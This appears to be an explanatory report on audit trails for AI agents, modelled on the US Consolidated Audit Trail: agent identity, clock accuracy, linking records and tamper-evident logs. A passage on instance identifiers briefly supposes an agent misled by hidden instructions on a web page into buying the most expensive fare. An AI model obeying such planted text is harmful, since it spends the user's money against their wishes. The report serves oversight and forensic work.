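| Model | The language model that the second company rents from a developer | Whether other agents built on the model have made the same mistake |
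| Product | The second company's booking agent, with its standing instructions and tools | Whether the company had told the agent to prefer flexible tickets |
| Instance | The running copy that handled this booking | What this copy had read before it paid, and what else it booked |
| Deployer | The travel company for the first agent; the second company for the other | Who has the logs, and who can stop the agent |
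| Principal | The traveller and, for the second agent, also the travel company | Who set the $600 limit, and whose money the agent spent |

The second agent has two principals, just as the second broker has two customers, because it takes instructions from the travel company, which is acting for the traveller. An investigator might never reach the traveller's original request if the log named only the travel company, while a log naming only the traveller would leave out the company that may have failed to pass on the spending limit. Each broker in the CAT reports which firm sent it the order, and the first broker also reports the customer's account. Deployers could record agents' instructions in the same way.

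Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. The report argues for identifying each instance of an agent, because when a system contains many copies of the same agent, a code for the model or type of agent can't show which copy did what. Suppose the second company is running 5,000 copies of its booking agent, and one of them reads a web page with hidden instructions to buy the most expensive fare. All 5,000 share a model and a product code, so only an instance code would distinguish the misled copy and show which of its later bookings the company should check.

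Reid and colleagues also want each agent's code to lead to a named owner accountable for the agent, and they describe three ways this link can break. Several people may share the account the agent uses, an agent may serve many people without recording whom each task was for, or the organisation may never have linked its agents' codes to the people responsible. If the second company uses one airline login for all its agents, for example, the airline's records will show thousands of bookings by the same user.

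The same report points out, however, that a harmful result can come from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. For example, the travel company's agent might have rounded the limit to "about $600", and the second agent might have treated taxes as extra. Instance codes would show what each agent did, but not which was to blame.

### Proposals and products

Chan and colleagues break the design of an agent identifier into three choices: which of the agent's outputs include it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. For example, a purchase might need an identifier even if an ordinary message does not. In a request to an outside service, the identifier could be a line in the request's header, like the information web browsers already send.

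They also propose attaching an "agent card", which could describe the underlying system and any tests it has been through, the instance's goals and permissions, and the people and companies involved. An airline could then refuse requests from agents that didn't meet its security standards. A regulator with a complaint about a scam could use the identifier on a payment to find the card, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

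Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in April 2025, also has agent cards, but they serve a different purpose. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe them as files in which an agent lists what it can do and how other agents should prove their identity to it. The travel company's agent could use such a card to decide whether to hand over the booking. The card would describe the service offered, much as the product row in the table does, but would not by itself show which copy of the agent did the work or for whom.

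Payment companies have gone furthest in releasing products. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and some bank customers can now authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and both banks can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. In a dispute about the $900 charge, such a system would settle whether an agent paid. The traveller would still need other records to show that the agent had permission to spend only $600.

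Other proposals are more general:

- Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself when it sends a request to a website, even if the site doesn't require it.
- Decentralised identifiers are codes whose holders can prove ownership cryptographically, without a central registry. A "verifiable credential" can add a signed statement, for example that a certain company is responsible for the agent.
- SPIFFE is an existing standard that gives cryptographic identities to running pieces of software. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend it for agents inside companies.

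The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also started a project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in 2026.

Most of the technology for agents to prove their identity exists, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. Reid and colleagues compare this with the problem of supplying websites with the certificates they need for secure connections. Let's Encrypt solved that problem by issuing certificates automatically and for free. Nobody has done the same for agents, and a company that runs one agent platform has little reason to issue identities to agents on other platforms.

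Identities are also difficult to cancel, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems address this by making credentials expire quickly, which works better for an agent that books one flight than for one that runs for months.

### Where the market model fails

The CCID depends on identity checks that have no equivalent for agents. US brokers have to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, either beforehand or within a reasonable time afterwards, so nearly every FDID corresponds to a verified person or company. Anyone can start an AI agent, and starting a thousand more is easy. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates that "machine identities" in businesses, which include agents but also ordinary automated accounts, already outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1.

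Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows what can happen without such checks. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. One person with many identities can make a bad product look popular or a dishonest seller look reliable. This is called a Sybil attack, and it resembles layering, except that it uses false identities instead of false orders.

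Instances are also too short-lived to treat as customers. A brokerage account may last for decades, but a sub-agent that compares fares may exist for ten seconds. An instance is more like an order, since both are numerous and short-lived. Brokers create their own codes for orders and accounts instead of waiting for a central body to issue them, and deployers could do the same for instances. A code for the deployer followed by the deployer's own code for the instance would be unique everywhere, as long as the deployer never reused an instance code. For a sub-agent, the record would also need the code of the agent that started it.

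The 2016 exemption supports this approach. Brokers could keep their own codes because a central system would match them to customers, but no such system exists for agents. If one person runs agents through five deployers, each deployer may keep excellent records and still be unable to tell that the five customers are the same person. Stock regulators had this problem before the CAT.

### Accountability and anonymous use

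Tying every agent to a person or company is most useful when something has gone wrong. Nobody can fine or imprison an agent, and banning it achieves little if it can return under a new name. A person can pay compensation and can lose access under every name. If agents' identities lead to their principals, a reputation system can also recognise that 500 good reviews came from one source. For this reason, Reid and colleagues suggest "proof of personhood", which would limit each human to one basic credential from which all of that person's agents get their identities. They acknowledge that the usual checks, such as official documents or phone numbers, do not scale easily.

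The objection is that requiring every agent to identify its principal could end anonymous use. People can now look up a disease, a debt adviser or a divorce lawyer without giving their names to every website they visit. They would lose that freedom if agents did the searching under such a rule. The requirement would also add to the surveillance risk that Chan and colleagues warned of. Stock markets are a poor guide here because customers had to identify themselves to brokers long before the CAT.

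In a compromise modeled on the CCID, an airline could receive proof that a verified person is responsible for the agent, along with a code for that person but no name. An investigator with a good reason could ask whoever verified the person to reveal the name. Chan and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for agent records, in which an independent party might have to approve such requests. The airline and the payment firm should receive different codes so that companies can't compare them to build a profile of the person.

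A plain hash of a US phone number would share the TID's weakness. The number has only ten digits, so the hash would be almost as easy to reverse as that of a tax number. Any code that websites could see would have to be generated with a secret key or at random. Someone would also have to guard the table linking codes to real people, which would be even more sensitive than the CAT's because it would cover far more than share trading.

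Another way to protect anonymity is to require identification only for actions that can do serious damage. The LTID, for example, applies only to people who trade in large amounts. Similarly, an agent could compare fares without identifying anyone, but would have to identify an accountable principal before spending more than a certain sum or changing other people's data. But a dishonest user could split one large task among many agents, each below the limit. To prevent this kind of splitting, the large-trader rule makes traders add up their own trades across all their accounts and register themselves. That works reasonably well for investment firms that the SEC can find and punish, but it would work badly for an unknown person running agents on a home computer.

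The companies that those agents deal with have more power over them than any regulator. Nobody can force a home user to register an agent, but an airline can refuse its bookings and a payment firm can refuse its charges. The payment firm in the example already knows whose card it is charging. Identity checks would therefore be easiest to enforce when an agent makes a payment, and hardest when it only reads websites and posts messages, as most agents on Moltbook did.

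## Synchronising clocks and putting events in order

Every report to the CAT includes the time of the event, taken from the reporting firm's clock. The times in the reports on the 1,000-share order therefore come from clocks at two brokers and two exchanges. If those clocks differ, the second broker can appear to have received the order before the first broker sent it.

### Why clocks disagree

Most computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. No two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate, and the rate changes with temperature and age. A crystal that runs fast by 20 parts in a million, which is ordinary for a cheap one, gains about 1.7 seconds a day. It is 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) ahead after five seconds and 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) ahead after 42 minutes.

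Computers correct this drift by checking a more accurate clock, usually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), in which a computer asks a server for the time. The answer is slightly old when it arrives, so the computer has to allow for the travel time. Suppose the computer sends its request when its own clock reads 0 milliseconds. The server receives the request when the server's clock reads 35 and replies at 36, and the reply arrives when the computer's clock reads 21. The request appears to have taken 35 milliseconds and the reply minus 15. If both took the same time, each took 10 milliseconds and the computer's clock is 25 milliseconds slow.

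The method's weakness is that it assumes both journeys took the same time. If a busy network delayed the request, so that it took 18 milliseconds while the reply took 2, the computer would misjudge its clock's error by 8 milliseconds and could not detect the mistake from the exchange alone.

Firms that need more accuracy can take the time from navigation satellites, which carry atomic clocks. A receiver on the roof can usually get within a microsecond of the reference time. The firm then passes the time to its computers, often with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which can use network equipment to record exactly when each timing message passes. CAT NMS, LLC's *Assessment of the Business Clock Synchronization Requirements of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2017) describes a survey of 143 firms, most of them brokers. Among those that knew what they used, about 46% named NTP, about 22% named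 satellite time and about 22% named PTP. Many used a combination. One firm complained of blocked and jammed satellite signals.

Correcting a clock can itself put events in the wrong order. If software sets a fast clock back by 30 milliseconds, an event just after the correction can get an earlier time than one just before it. Many systems avoid this by slowing the clock slightly until the error is gone. Logging software can also number the records, so that their order doesn't depend on the clock.

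### Fine timestamps and accurate ones

A timestamp's granularity is the smallest unit of time it records, and its accuracy is how close it is to the reference time. A kitchen clock with a second hand has a granularity of one second, even if it is ten minutes slow.

CAT timestamps for electronic events are recorded to the millisecond or finer. According to an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, a broker whose systems record finer times than milliseconds has to report them. A broker can therefore report a time to the microsecond from a clock that is wrong by 50 milliseconds.

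The extra digits still help to order events timed by the same clock, because a steady error affects them all equally, but they do not help to order events across different firms. An exchange may receive several thousand orders a second, and timestamps in whole seconds would give them all the same time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) set a minimum granularity for timestamps partly for this reason.

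### What the CAT's limits allow

A clock tolerance is the largest permitted gap between a firm's clock and the reference time, which in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* gives these limits:

- 50 milliseconds for brokers
- 100 microseconds for the exchanges and FINRA
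- one second for clocks used only for manual events, such as an order that a person handles by hand

Brokers had to meet the 50-millisecond limit from March 2017, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-09*. The older trail, OATS, had allowed one second. Brokers must also log each synchronisation and its result. The CAT's operators expect them to synchronise before the market opens and check again during the day, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What clock synchronization procedures are required*.

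These tolerances limit what anyone can learn from two timestamps. Suppose one clock may be off by up to e1 in either direction, and another by up to e2. In the worst case, one is fast and the other slow, and they differ by e1 + e2. If their timestamps for two events are d apart, the true gap is between d − (e1 + e2) and d + (e1 + e2). If d is larger than e1 + e2, the whole range is above zero, so the event with the later timestamp happened later. If d is smaller, the range includes negative values, so the events could have happened in either order.

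| Clocks | e1 + e2 | Order uncertain if the timestamps are closer than |
|---|---|---|
| Two brokers | 50 ms + 50 ms | 100 milliseconds |
| A broker and an exchange | 50 ms + 0.1 ms | 50.1 milliseconds |
| Two exchanges | 100 µs + 100 µs | 200 microseconds |

Cutting both timestamps to whole milliseconds can add almost another millisecond of doubt.

Suppose an investigator suspects that someone at the first broker leaked the customer's order to a trading firm, whose computers then bought the same stock through a third broker. The trading firm's order has a timestamp 40 milliseconds before the customer's. If both clocks were right, the trading firm can't have been reacting to the customer's order. But the two clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so the customer's order may have come first, and the investigator can't tell from the timestamps whether the firm was reacting to it.

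The limit is the worst case the rules permit. If the synchronisation logs showed that both brokers' clocks were within 5 milliseconds that morning, the uncertain gap would shrink to 10 milliseconds and the trading firm would be cleared. A record of each clock's actual error can therefore be as useful as a stricter rule.

### The argument over tighter limits

The draft plan for the CAT set a 50-millisecond clock tolerance, which SEC Commissioner Kara Stein thought far too loose. Markets Media reported Stein as saying that regulators could sequence only 8% of unrelated stock trades at that tolerance. Stein also pointed out that Nasdaq required exchanges trading its stocks to keep within 100 microseconds, a limit 500 times tighter.

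The SEC adopted the tighter limit for exchanges in November 2016 to help regulators put events on different exchanges in order, according to the SEC statement quoted in RNT Foundation's *100 microseconds New Standard for US Markets* (2016). The exchanges had proposed the limit themselves after finding that their electronic systems met it, with an average error of about 36 microseconds over five trading days.

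Brokers kept the 50-millisecond limit. The SEC accepted that a tighter limit could sometimes improve the sequencing of events, but it worried about the cost and considered 50 milliseconds acceptable for the first phases of reporting. It also rejected a single standard for every kind of firm and system, and told the exchanges and FINRA to look into finer distinctions between them.

Even a 50-millisecond limit had met resistance when FINRA proposed it for its own rules in 2014. The Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group, surveyed firms and put the average cost at roughly half a million dollars each. It found that 39% of respondents had clocks outside the proposed limit. The 2017 survey suggests that most firms faced a smaller cost. Of those that knew their initial cost of complying with the CAT's limits, whether actual or expected, about 70% put it below $100,000. Both surveys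 could be right if a few large firms spent far more than the rest.

The same survey asked about limits of 5 milliseconds, 1 millisecond, 500 microseconds and 100 microseconds. About a quarter of respondents expected no initial cost to reach 5 milliseconds, but only 9% expected none to reach 100 microseconds. Some large brokers estimated that getting below a millisecond would cost $5 million or more. Among firms running off-exchange trading venues, about 57% expected to pay between $1 million and $20 million to reach 100 microseconds. This last figure is weak evidence because it probably represents four venues out of only seven that answered, given that nearly all the percentages for this group are multiples of 14.

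About 64% of respondents already kept their clocks within 50 milliseconds, though most of these were large brokers. Nearly half of those answering did not know how often their clocks went outside the tolerance. CAT NMS, LLC concluded that the exchanges and FINRA should keep the limits unchanged until they had seen how well the CAT could link and order events. They were still asking whether to tighten the brokers' limit seven years later, in CAT NMS Plan's *2024 Business Clock Survey* (2024).

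David Weiss, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, proposed tying each firm's clock tolerance to the speed of its fastest orders. He told Markets Media that a firm that sends an order in 500 microseconds might get a tolerance ten times as long, or 5 milliseconds. The clocks of two such firms could still differ by up to 10 milliseconds, long enough for either firm to send twenty orders one after another. But the principle makes sense, since a slow firm gains little from an expensive clock.

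### Europe's limits for fast trading

European rules already work roughly this way. From January 2018, firms using high-frequency trading techniques had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference. The limit was one second for voice trading and privately negotiated deals, because people take time to agree a trade and enter it into a system, and one millisecond for all other trading.

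A regulation from the European Commission (2025) replaced these rules on 2 March 2026. It kept the 100-microsecond limit on clock error for high-frequency firms but required timestamps in units of 0.1 microseconds instead of one. A compliant clock can now be wrong by a thousand times the smallest unit it records, so the finer timestamps help to separate events within one firm but not events at different firms.

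| | United States | European Union since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges' electronic systems | 100 microseconds | 100 microseconds, or 1 millisecond for slower systems |
| High-frequency trading firms | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Other electronic trading by brokers | 50 milliseconds | No figure in the new table; previously 1 millisecond |
| Manual or voice trading | 1 second | 1 second |

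The order of events at two high-frequency firms can thus be uncertain when the events are up to 100 milliseconds apart in the United States, but only up to 200 microseconds apart in Europe. The stricter limit may be within reach of American brokers. Interactive Brokers' *Clock Synchronization Attestation* reports that the firm's servers are within 10 microseconds of UTC using NTP, while one firm in the 2017 survey had spent $1 million to $2 million to reach the same accuracy.

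The European rules also require a firm to identify the exact point in its system where it applies a timestamp, and to show that this point stays the same. Even with perfect clocks, two brokers' timestamps would be misleading if one broker recorded an order when it arrived and the other only after checking the customer's credit.

### Putting events in order without a clock

The sequence of some events is obvious even when the clocks are wrong. Suppose one broker sends an order to another, and it takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. The first broker's clock is 30 milliseconds fast and the second's is 30 milliseconds slow, both within the CAT's tolerance. According to the timestamps, the order arrived 40 milliseconds before it was sent. An investigator who knows that both reports describe the same handover can ignore the timestamps, because an order can't arrive before it is sent.

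The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned this reasoning into a general method in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). Lamport defined a relation called "happened before". Event A happened before event B if any of these is true:

- A and B took place in the same process, such as one running program, and A came first.
- A is the sending of a message and B is the receipt of the same message.
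- A happened before some other event, which happened before B.

Two events are "concurrent" if neither happened before the other, meaning that no chain of steps and messages leads from one to the other. Concurrent events may be hours apart, but the records show no way for either to have influenced the other.

Lamport also showed how to number events to fit this relation. Each process keeps a counter and raises it at every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number if it isn't already higher. An event then always has a lower number than anything it led to. But a lower number doesn't show that one event led to another, or even that it happened first, because concurrent events get numbers too. A record is more useful to an investigator if it identifies the earlier record that prompted it, which requires identifiers that both organisations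 recognise.

The method fails when people communicate outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a different computer. Neither computer has a record of the call, so the friend's request can get the lower number. The suspected leak at the first broker is a similar problem. If someone passed on the customer's order by private message, no CAT report would connect that order to the trading firm's purchase, and the investigator would have only the timestamps to work with. Markets need accurate clocks in large part because regulators are often looking for connections that the people involved left out of the record.

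### Two sub-agents and one budget

Suppose the second company's agent splits the travel booking between two sub-agents running on different computers, one for the outbound flight and one for the return. Each reads the $600 budget from a shared file, finds a seat for $450 and reserves it. Both report back, and the agent pays $900.

If each record identifies the step that prompted it, these links establish the order of most events, even if the airline's clock is a minute slow. They show that the agent started both sub-agents before either reserved a seat, that each sub-agent read the budget before making its own reservation, and that both reservations came before the payment.

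The links don't show whether the return sub-agent read the budget before or after the outbound sub-agent reserved its seat. If it read the budget before, the $600 figure was still correct, and the mistake was to let two sub-agents spend the same money. If it read the budget afterwards, the file should have shown $150, and the company needs to find out why nothing had updated it. With both clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, the timestamps would establish the order if they were three seconds apart, but not if they were 60 milliseconds apart.

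Numbering events is a cheaper solution than better clocks. If the reservation software deducts the cost from the budget file, the software that manages the file can number every read and change in the order it handles them. An exchange does much the same when it puts incoming orders in a queue.

### How accurate an agent's clock needs to be

The rest of the argument is inference, because the clock measurements come from brokers and exchanges, not from companies that run agents. Most steps in an agent's work take seconds, since a language model has to read its input and write a reply. Timestamps will put two events that are two seconds apart in the right order if each clock is off by less than a second. A working NTP connection normally keeps clocks much more accurate than that. For bookings, research and office work, ordinary network time and links between records will often be enough to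 establish the order of events.

Which moment a company records may matter more than the accuracy of its clock. If a model takes eight seconds to choose a flight, one company might record when it starts and another when it finishes. Their timestamps would then differ by eight seconds, 80 times the possible gap between two brokers' clocks. Recording both the start and the finish of each step avoids the problem.

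Accurate clocks at a few large companies can also make up for inaccurate ones elsewhere. Suppose the clock on a home computer running an agent is an hour wrong, perhaps because its owner changed it. An airline's records show that the airline sent the agent a fare at 10:00:05 and received the resulting booking request at 10:00:12. The agent must have chosen the flight within those seven seconds, whatever time its own log gives.

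Another inexpensive measure comes from the reporting of options quotes. Options market makers produced about 18 billion quote records a day, and in 2016 the SEC allowed a plan under which only the exchanges would report them. Market makers would tell the exchange when they sent each quote, and the exchange would report that time along with its own. An airline could likewise store the time that an agent put on its request beside the time the request arrived. If the recorded arrival times were regularly earlier than the sending times, the airline would know that the clocks disagreed and the minimum size of the difference.

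Tighter clock tolerances become worthwhile when many agents act on one shared system and react to each other's effects on it, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. For example, thousands of agents might compete for cheap seats while the airline's software raises the fare after each sale. The airline can number the requests as they arrive, but those numbers don't show which agents had already decided to buy and which were responding to the rising price. The agents' logs contain no messages between them, because they learn of each other's purchases only through the fare. To separate the two groups, an investigator has to compare each agent's timestamps with the airline's. If fares change every 20 milliseconds, a tolerance of 50 milliseconds is too loose, and the tolerances of the agent's clock and the airline's clock should add up to less than 20 milliseconds.

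## Linking reports into one history and finding errors

The twelve reports on the 1,000-share order reach the CAT in separate files from two brokers and two exchanges, along with reports on every other order that day. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the system, has to find the twelve and join them. It compares codes instead of times, so a broker's slow clock doesn't prevent a match.

### The daisy chain

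In 2010 the SEC proposed that every order carry one identifier from the customer's broker to the exchange. The rule it adopted in 2012 also allowed a series of identifiers, and the exchanges and FINRA chose that option. Each firm uses its own code for the order, and when one firm passes the order to another, both report a shared code for the handover. FINRA CAT's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain". Each firm's reports link directly only to those of the firms it received the order from or sent it to.

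The table shows how this would work for the 1,000-share order, with invented codes.

| Reports | Firm's own order code | Handover code |
|---|---|---|
| First broker: new order; cancellation | A17 | |
| First broker: route to the second broker | A17 | AB_0001 |
| Second broker: order accepted | B902 | AB_0001 |
| Second broker: route of 600 shares | B902 | X11 |
| Second broker: route of 400 shares | B902 | X12 |
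| Second broker: cancellation | B902 | |
| First exchange: order accepted | E40 | X11 |
| First exchange: trade | E40 | |
| Second exchange: order accepted | F73 | X12 |
| Second exchange: trade; cancellation | F73 | |

The system joins reports that share a code. A17 connects the first broker's three reports, AB_0001 connects them to the second broker's, and X11 and X12 add the exchanges' reports. The system then gives all twelve reports the same code, the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator who searches for that code gets everything from the customer's account to the 300 cancelled shares.

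Two firms may use the same short code, so the system also compares other details. For a handover between brokers, the sender, receiver, date, security and handover code must all match. For an order sent to an exchange, the name of the connection must match too.

Linking still depends on the date, but not on the time of day. Read literally, the rules would leave an order unlinked if one broker sent it just before midnight and the other received it just after. This is rare today, but it could become more common because exchanges are pushing for trading almost around the clock.

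### What one wrong character does

Handover codes have to match exactly for two firms' reports to be linked. FINRA CAT's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter* gives the example of a code sent as AB_0001 that the receiving firm reports as AB001.

If the second broker made this mistake, the twelve reports would split into two groups. The first broker's three reports would show that a customer ordered 1,000 shares and cancelled 300, but not what happened to the other 700. The remaining nine would show 700 shares bought on two exchanges for an unknown customer, because only the first broker reports the customer's account. Surveillance software searching for that customer's trades would miss these purchases.

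A mistake in X12 would do less harm. It would disconnect the second exchange's three reports from the customer, but the 600 shares bought on the first exchange would still be linked to the customer. A break nearer the start of the chain disconnects more of the history.

An investigator may not be able to repair the break by matching orders on price, size and approximate time, because many brokers may send orders for 1,000 shares of a popular stock at $10.00 in the same second. The SEC warned in 2016 that regulators may be unable to link records accurately if the fields the records share aren't detailed enough, and that linking by hand delays investigations.

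Reusing a code causes a different problem. If the first broker sends the second broker two orders for the same stock on the same day, both with the code AB_0001, the system can't match each acceptance to its order, so it leaves all of them unlinked. A broker with several connections to the same firm can easily make this mistake, because common messaging protocols require codes to be unique only within each connection.

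Firms also have to agree on which of a broker's identifiers to use, since both sides must report the same one. FINRA CAT publishes a default for each broker, but tells firms not to treat the list as a substitute for talking to each other. FINRA CAT's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) explains how to fill in the matching fields for each exchange.

Some missing matches are not errors. If the second exchange had refused the 400-share order, it would have had no acceptance to report, and the second broker would have marked the route as rejected. The system still looks for a match in case the two firms disagree about what happened, but it doesn't penalise the broker if it finds none. The chain ends when a broker sends an order to a foreign firm that doesn't report to the CAT.

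### Three days to correct a report

Suppose the customer places the 1,000-share order at 11 a.m. on a Monday in a week without holidays. The brokers then have these deadlines, all in Eastern Time:

- **Tuesday, 8 a.m.:** both brokers must have sent their reports.
- **Tuesday, noon:** FINRA CAT tells them which records failed to link.
- **Thursday, 8 a.m.:** they must have corrected any errors.

The system checks the files before linking any records. It rejects a record if, for example, a required field is empty or a date is in the wrong format, and it leaves rejected records out of the matching. So if the first broker's route report has a badly formatted price, the second broker's valid acceptance report will have nothing to match.

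When a record fails to link, FINRA CAT notifies both the firm that filed it and the other firm named in it. The named firm's error stays open until someone repairs the record, so that firm has a reason to call the filer about a mistake such as a missing underscore.

The matching does not compare price or size, so if the second broker reported 100 shares instead of 1,000, the handover would still link. Firms have to find mistakes like this themselves and correct them by the same Thursday deadline. FINRA recommends they compare their CAT reports with their own order and trade records and check the feedback every day, even when their error rate is low.

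### Error rates and fines

The CAT plan the SEC approved in 2016 set an initial maximum error rate of 5%. While OATS was still running, FINRA suggested that a firm could report only to CAT if its CAT error rate stayed below 5% before corrections and below 2% after them, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

Brokers now do much better than that. CAT NMS Plan's April, July and August 2026 newsletters give the rates for March, June and July.

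| 2026 | Stocks | Options |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
| June | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

The July error rate for stocks was about one in 1,100 records. The March rate was five times as high, so one good month is weak evidence of the long-run rate. Even at the July rate, a billion records would contain about 904,000 errors.

These figures also cover less than the error rate defined in Rule 613, which is the share of events whose reports don't fully and accurately reflect what happened in the market. The published rate is the number of compliance errors divided by the number of records processed, so it omits errors that nobody has found. It also includes errors other than handovers that fail to link, so it doesn't measure how often those failures occur.

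Large reporting errors can last for years. In 2024, FINRA fined Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, $1 million for reports going back to June 2020. The firm misreported some details of about 42.2 billion events, making 33 types of error, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024). ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that FINRA fined Goldman Sachs $1.4 million in 2025 over 36.6 billion events.

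The fines come to about $1 for every 42,000 events at Citadel Securities and every 26,000 at Goldman Sachs. Fines this small can't do much to deter firms of that size. The daily notices, short deadlines, and monthly report cards that let each broker compare itself with similar firms probably do more to keep error rates down.

### Why long chains break

A small failure rate at each handover can leave a large share of histories incomplete. If each handover links with probability p, and failures are independent, a history with n handovers is complete with probability pⁿ. The table shows the percentage of complete histories.

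| Handovers | 99% link | 99.9% link | 99.99% link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 66.9% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% | 98.0% |

The 1,000-share order has three handovers, so if each handover had a 99% success rate, 97% of such orders would have complete histories. AI agents can have much longer histories. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days. For 99% of histories with forty handovers to be complete, no more than about one handover in 4,000 could fail.

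Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and the number of complete histories depends on how the failures are distributed. If 100 histories have ten handovers each and ten of the 1,000 handovers fail, 90 histories are complete when each failure falls in a different history, and 99 are complete when all ten fall in the same one. With forty handovers per history and the same 1% failure rate, the number of complete histories could be anywhere from 60 to 99.

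Failures tend to cluster because one company's faulty software breaks every history that passes through it. Clustering leaves a larger share of histories complete than if the same number of failures were scattered at random, but this is little help to an investigator interested in that company. The missing links are also more likely to matter if the company had a reason to leave them out.

### Passing an identifier from agent to agent

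Software engineers already use a method called distributed tracing to follow requests through many computers. Trace Context, a widely used standard for it from the World Wide Web Consortium, resembles the single identifier that the SEC first proposed for orders.

In the travel booking, the travel company's agent would create a trace identifier, say T1, and a separate code for each of its steps. When it hands the task to the second company's agent, it sends T1 and the code of the step that made the request. The second agent records both, gives its own step a new code, and passes T1 and the new code to the airline and the payment firm. Anyone who can collect all the records marked T1 can then work out which step led to which.

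If the second company's software drops T1, the airline receives a request with no identifier and starts a new trace, T2. The T1 records end when the travel company hands over the task, and the T2 records begin with an unexplained request for a seat. The $600 limit is in one history and the $900 fare is in the other, just as the wrong underscore separated the customer from the trades.

A company may have good reason to drop the identifier it receives. Trace Context allows it to start a new trace instead, which protects its systems from outsiders who send misleading or excessive tracing data. To keep the history connected, the second company only has to record T1 beside its new identifier, as the second broker does to connect AB_0001 to B902.

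The daisy chain may also suit agents better than a single identifier because it limits which companies can find out that they served the same task. If every company receives T1, any two of them can find this out by comparing records. With a different code for each handover, the airline and the payment firm have no code in common, but an investigator with access to the second company's records can still link the airline's records to the payment firm's.

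Ordinary tracing also leaves gaps, because many companies keep only a sample of traces. A few thousand are enough to show engineers why a website is slow, but a traveller disputing a $900 charge needs the record of that particular booking. Companies can save money by sampling harmless searches, but they should record every handover that leads to a payment or a change in someone else's data.

An agent that books through the airline's public website, filling in forms as a person would, can't easily add a tracing code to its requests. The airline's booking reference could serve instead, since both sides receive it, and the payment firm's authorisation number could do the same for the charge. These codes exist only once a booking or payment has gone through, so they wouldn't connect the earlier searches.

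### Keeping records on both sides

Tool providers could keep their own records of each request, including the handover code, the time, the account that made it and the result. This would protect agent logs in the way that two-sided reporting protects the CAT.

Suppose the second company's log shows one fare search and one booking, but the airline's log shows two bookings and a cancellation under the same account. The company's log is incomplete, perhaps because the agent reached the airline by a route the recorder didn't cover. Nobody could detect this from the company's log alone, however carefully the company had protected it.

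No central system makes this comparison for agents, but the companies could make it themselves. Online shops already check their sales against the payment firm's reports. Similarly, the airline could send the second company a daily list of handover codes, and software could look for codes that appear in only one company's records. The list wouldn't need to contain travellers' names or messages.

The CAT's timetable suggests doing this every day instead of waiting for a complaint. If a software update stops the agent from passing on its codes, a company that checks daily loses a day of links. A company that checks only after an incident may find months of unconnected records, and by then the airline may have deleted its records.

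Two-sided records have limits. If an agent deletes a file on its own company's computer, no outside company has a record of it. The airline may also keep poor records, or may have caused the problem and want to hide it. Small tool providers would object to the cost, as brokers did. It would be reasonable to start with services that take payments or change important data, since most of them already keep transaction records.

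### Making changes visible

Linking helps find missing records, but a company could also alter its records after an incident. A hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before it, makes such changes easier to detect. Sharif's proposed log format uses this method.

A simple calculation can stand in for a real hash function. Each record's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous record's code by 7, adding the amount in the new record and dividing by 997. For the first record, the previous code is taken as zero.

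| Record | Contents | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task received, limit $600 | 0 | 600 |
| 2 | Airline quotes $900 | 600 | 115 |
| 3 | Card charged $900 | 115 | 708 |

Suppose the second company later changes the limit in record 1 to $900 so that the charge looks authorised. The code for record 1 becomes 900, but record 2 still lists 600 as the previous code, so a checker can see that something has changed. If the company removes record 2 instead, record 3 still refers to code 115, which no longer belongs to any record.

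The company could recalculate the whole chain. With a limit of $900, the three codes become 900, 221 and 453, and the altered log is consistent again. The change can then be detected only by comparing the last code with the original, 708, so someone outside the company needs a copy of the original code. Anyone could find a different record with the same code in this toy version, but real hash functions produce much longer codes and make this impractical.

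A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the company wrote it. If the second agent had misread the limit as $900 from the start, the chain would preserve the mistake. It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent never logged the airline's quote, records 1 and 3 would still form a valid chain.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a recorder of this kind, published in September 2026. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which automatic checks ran, whether a person approved, what the software then did, and what changed as a result. It also stores the sources the agent had used, the versions of its software, and who delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

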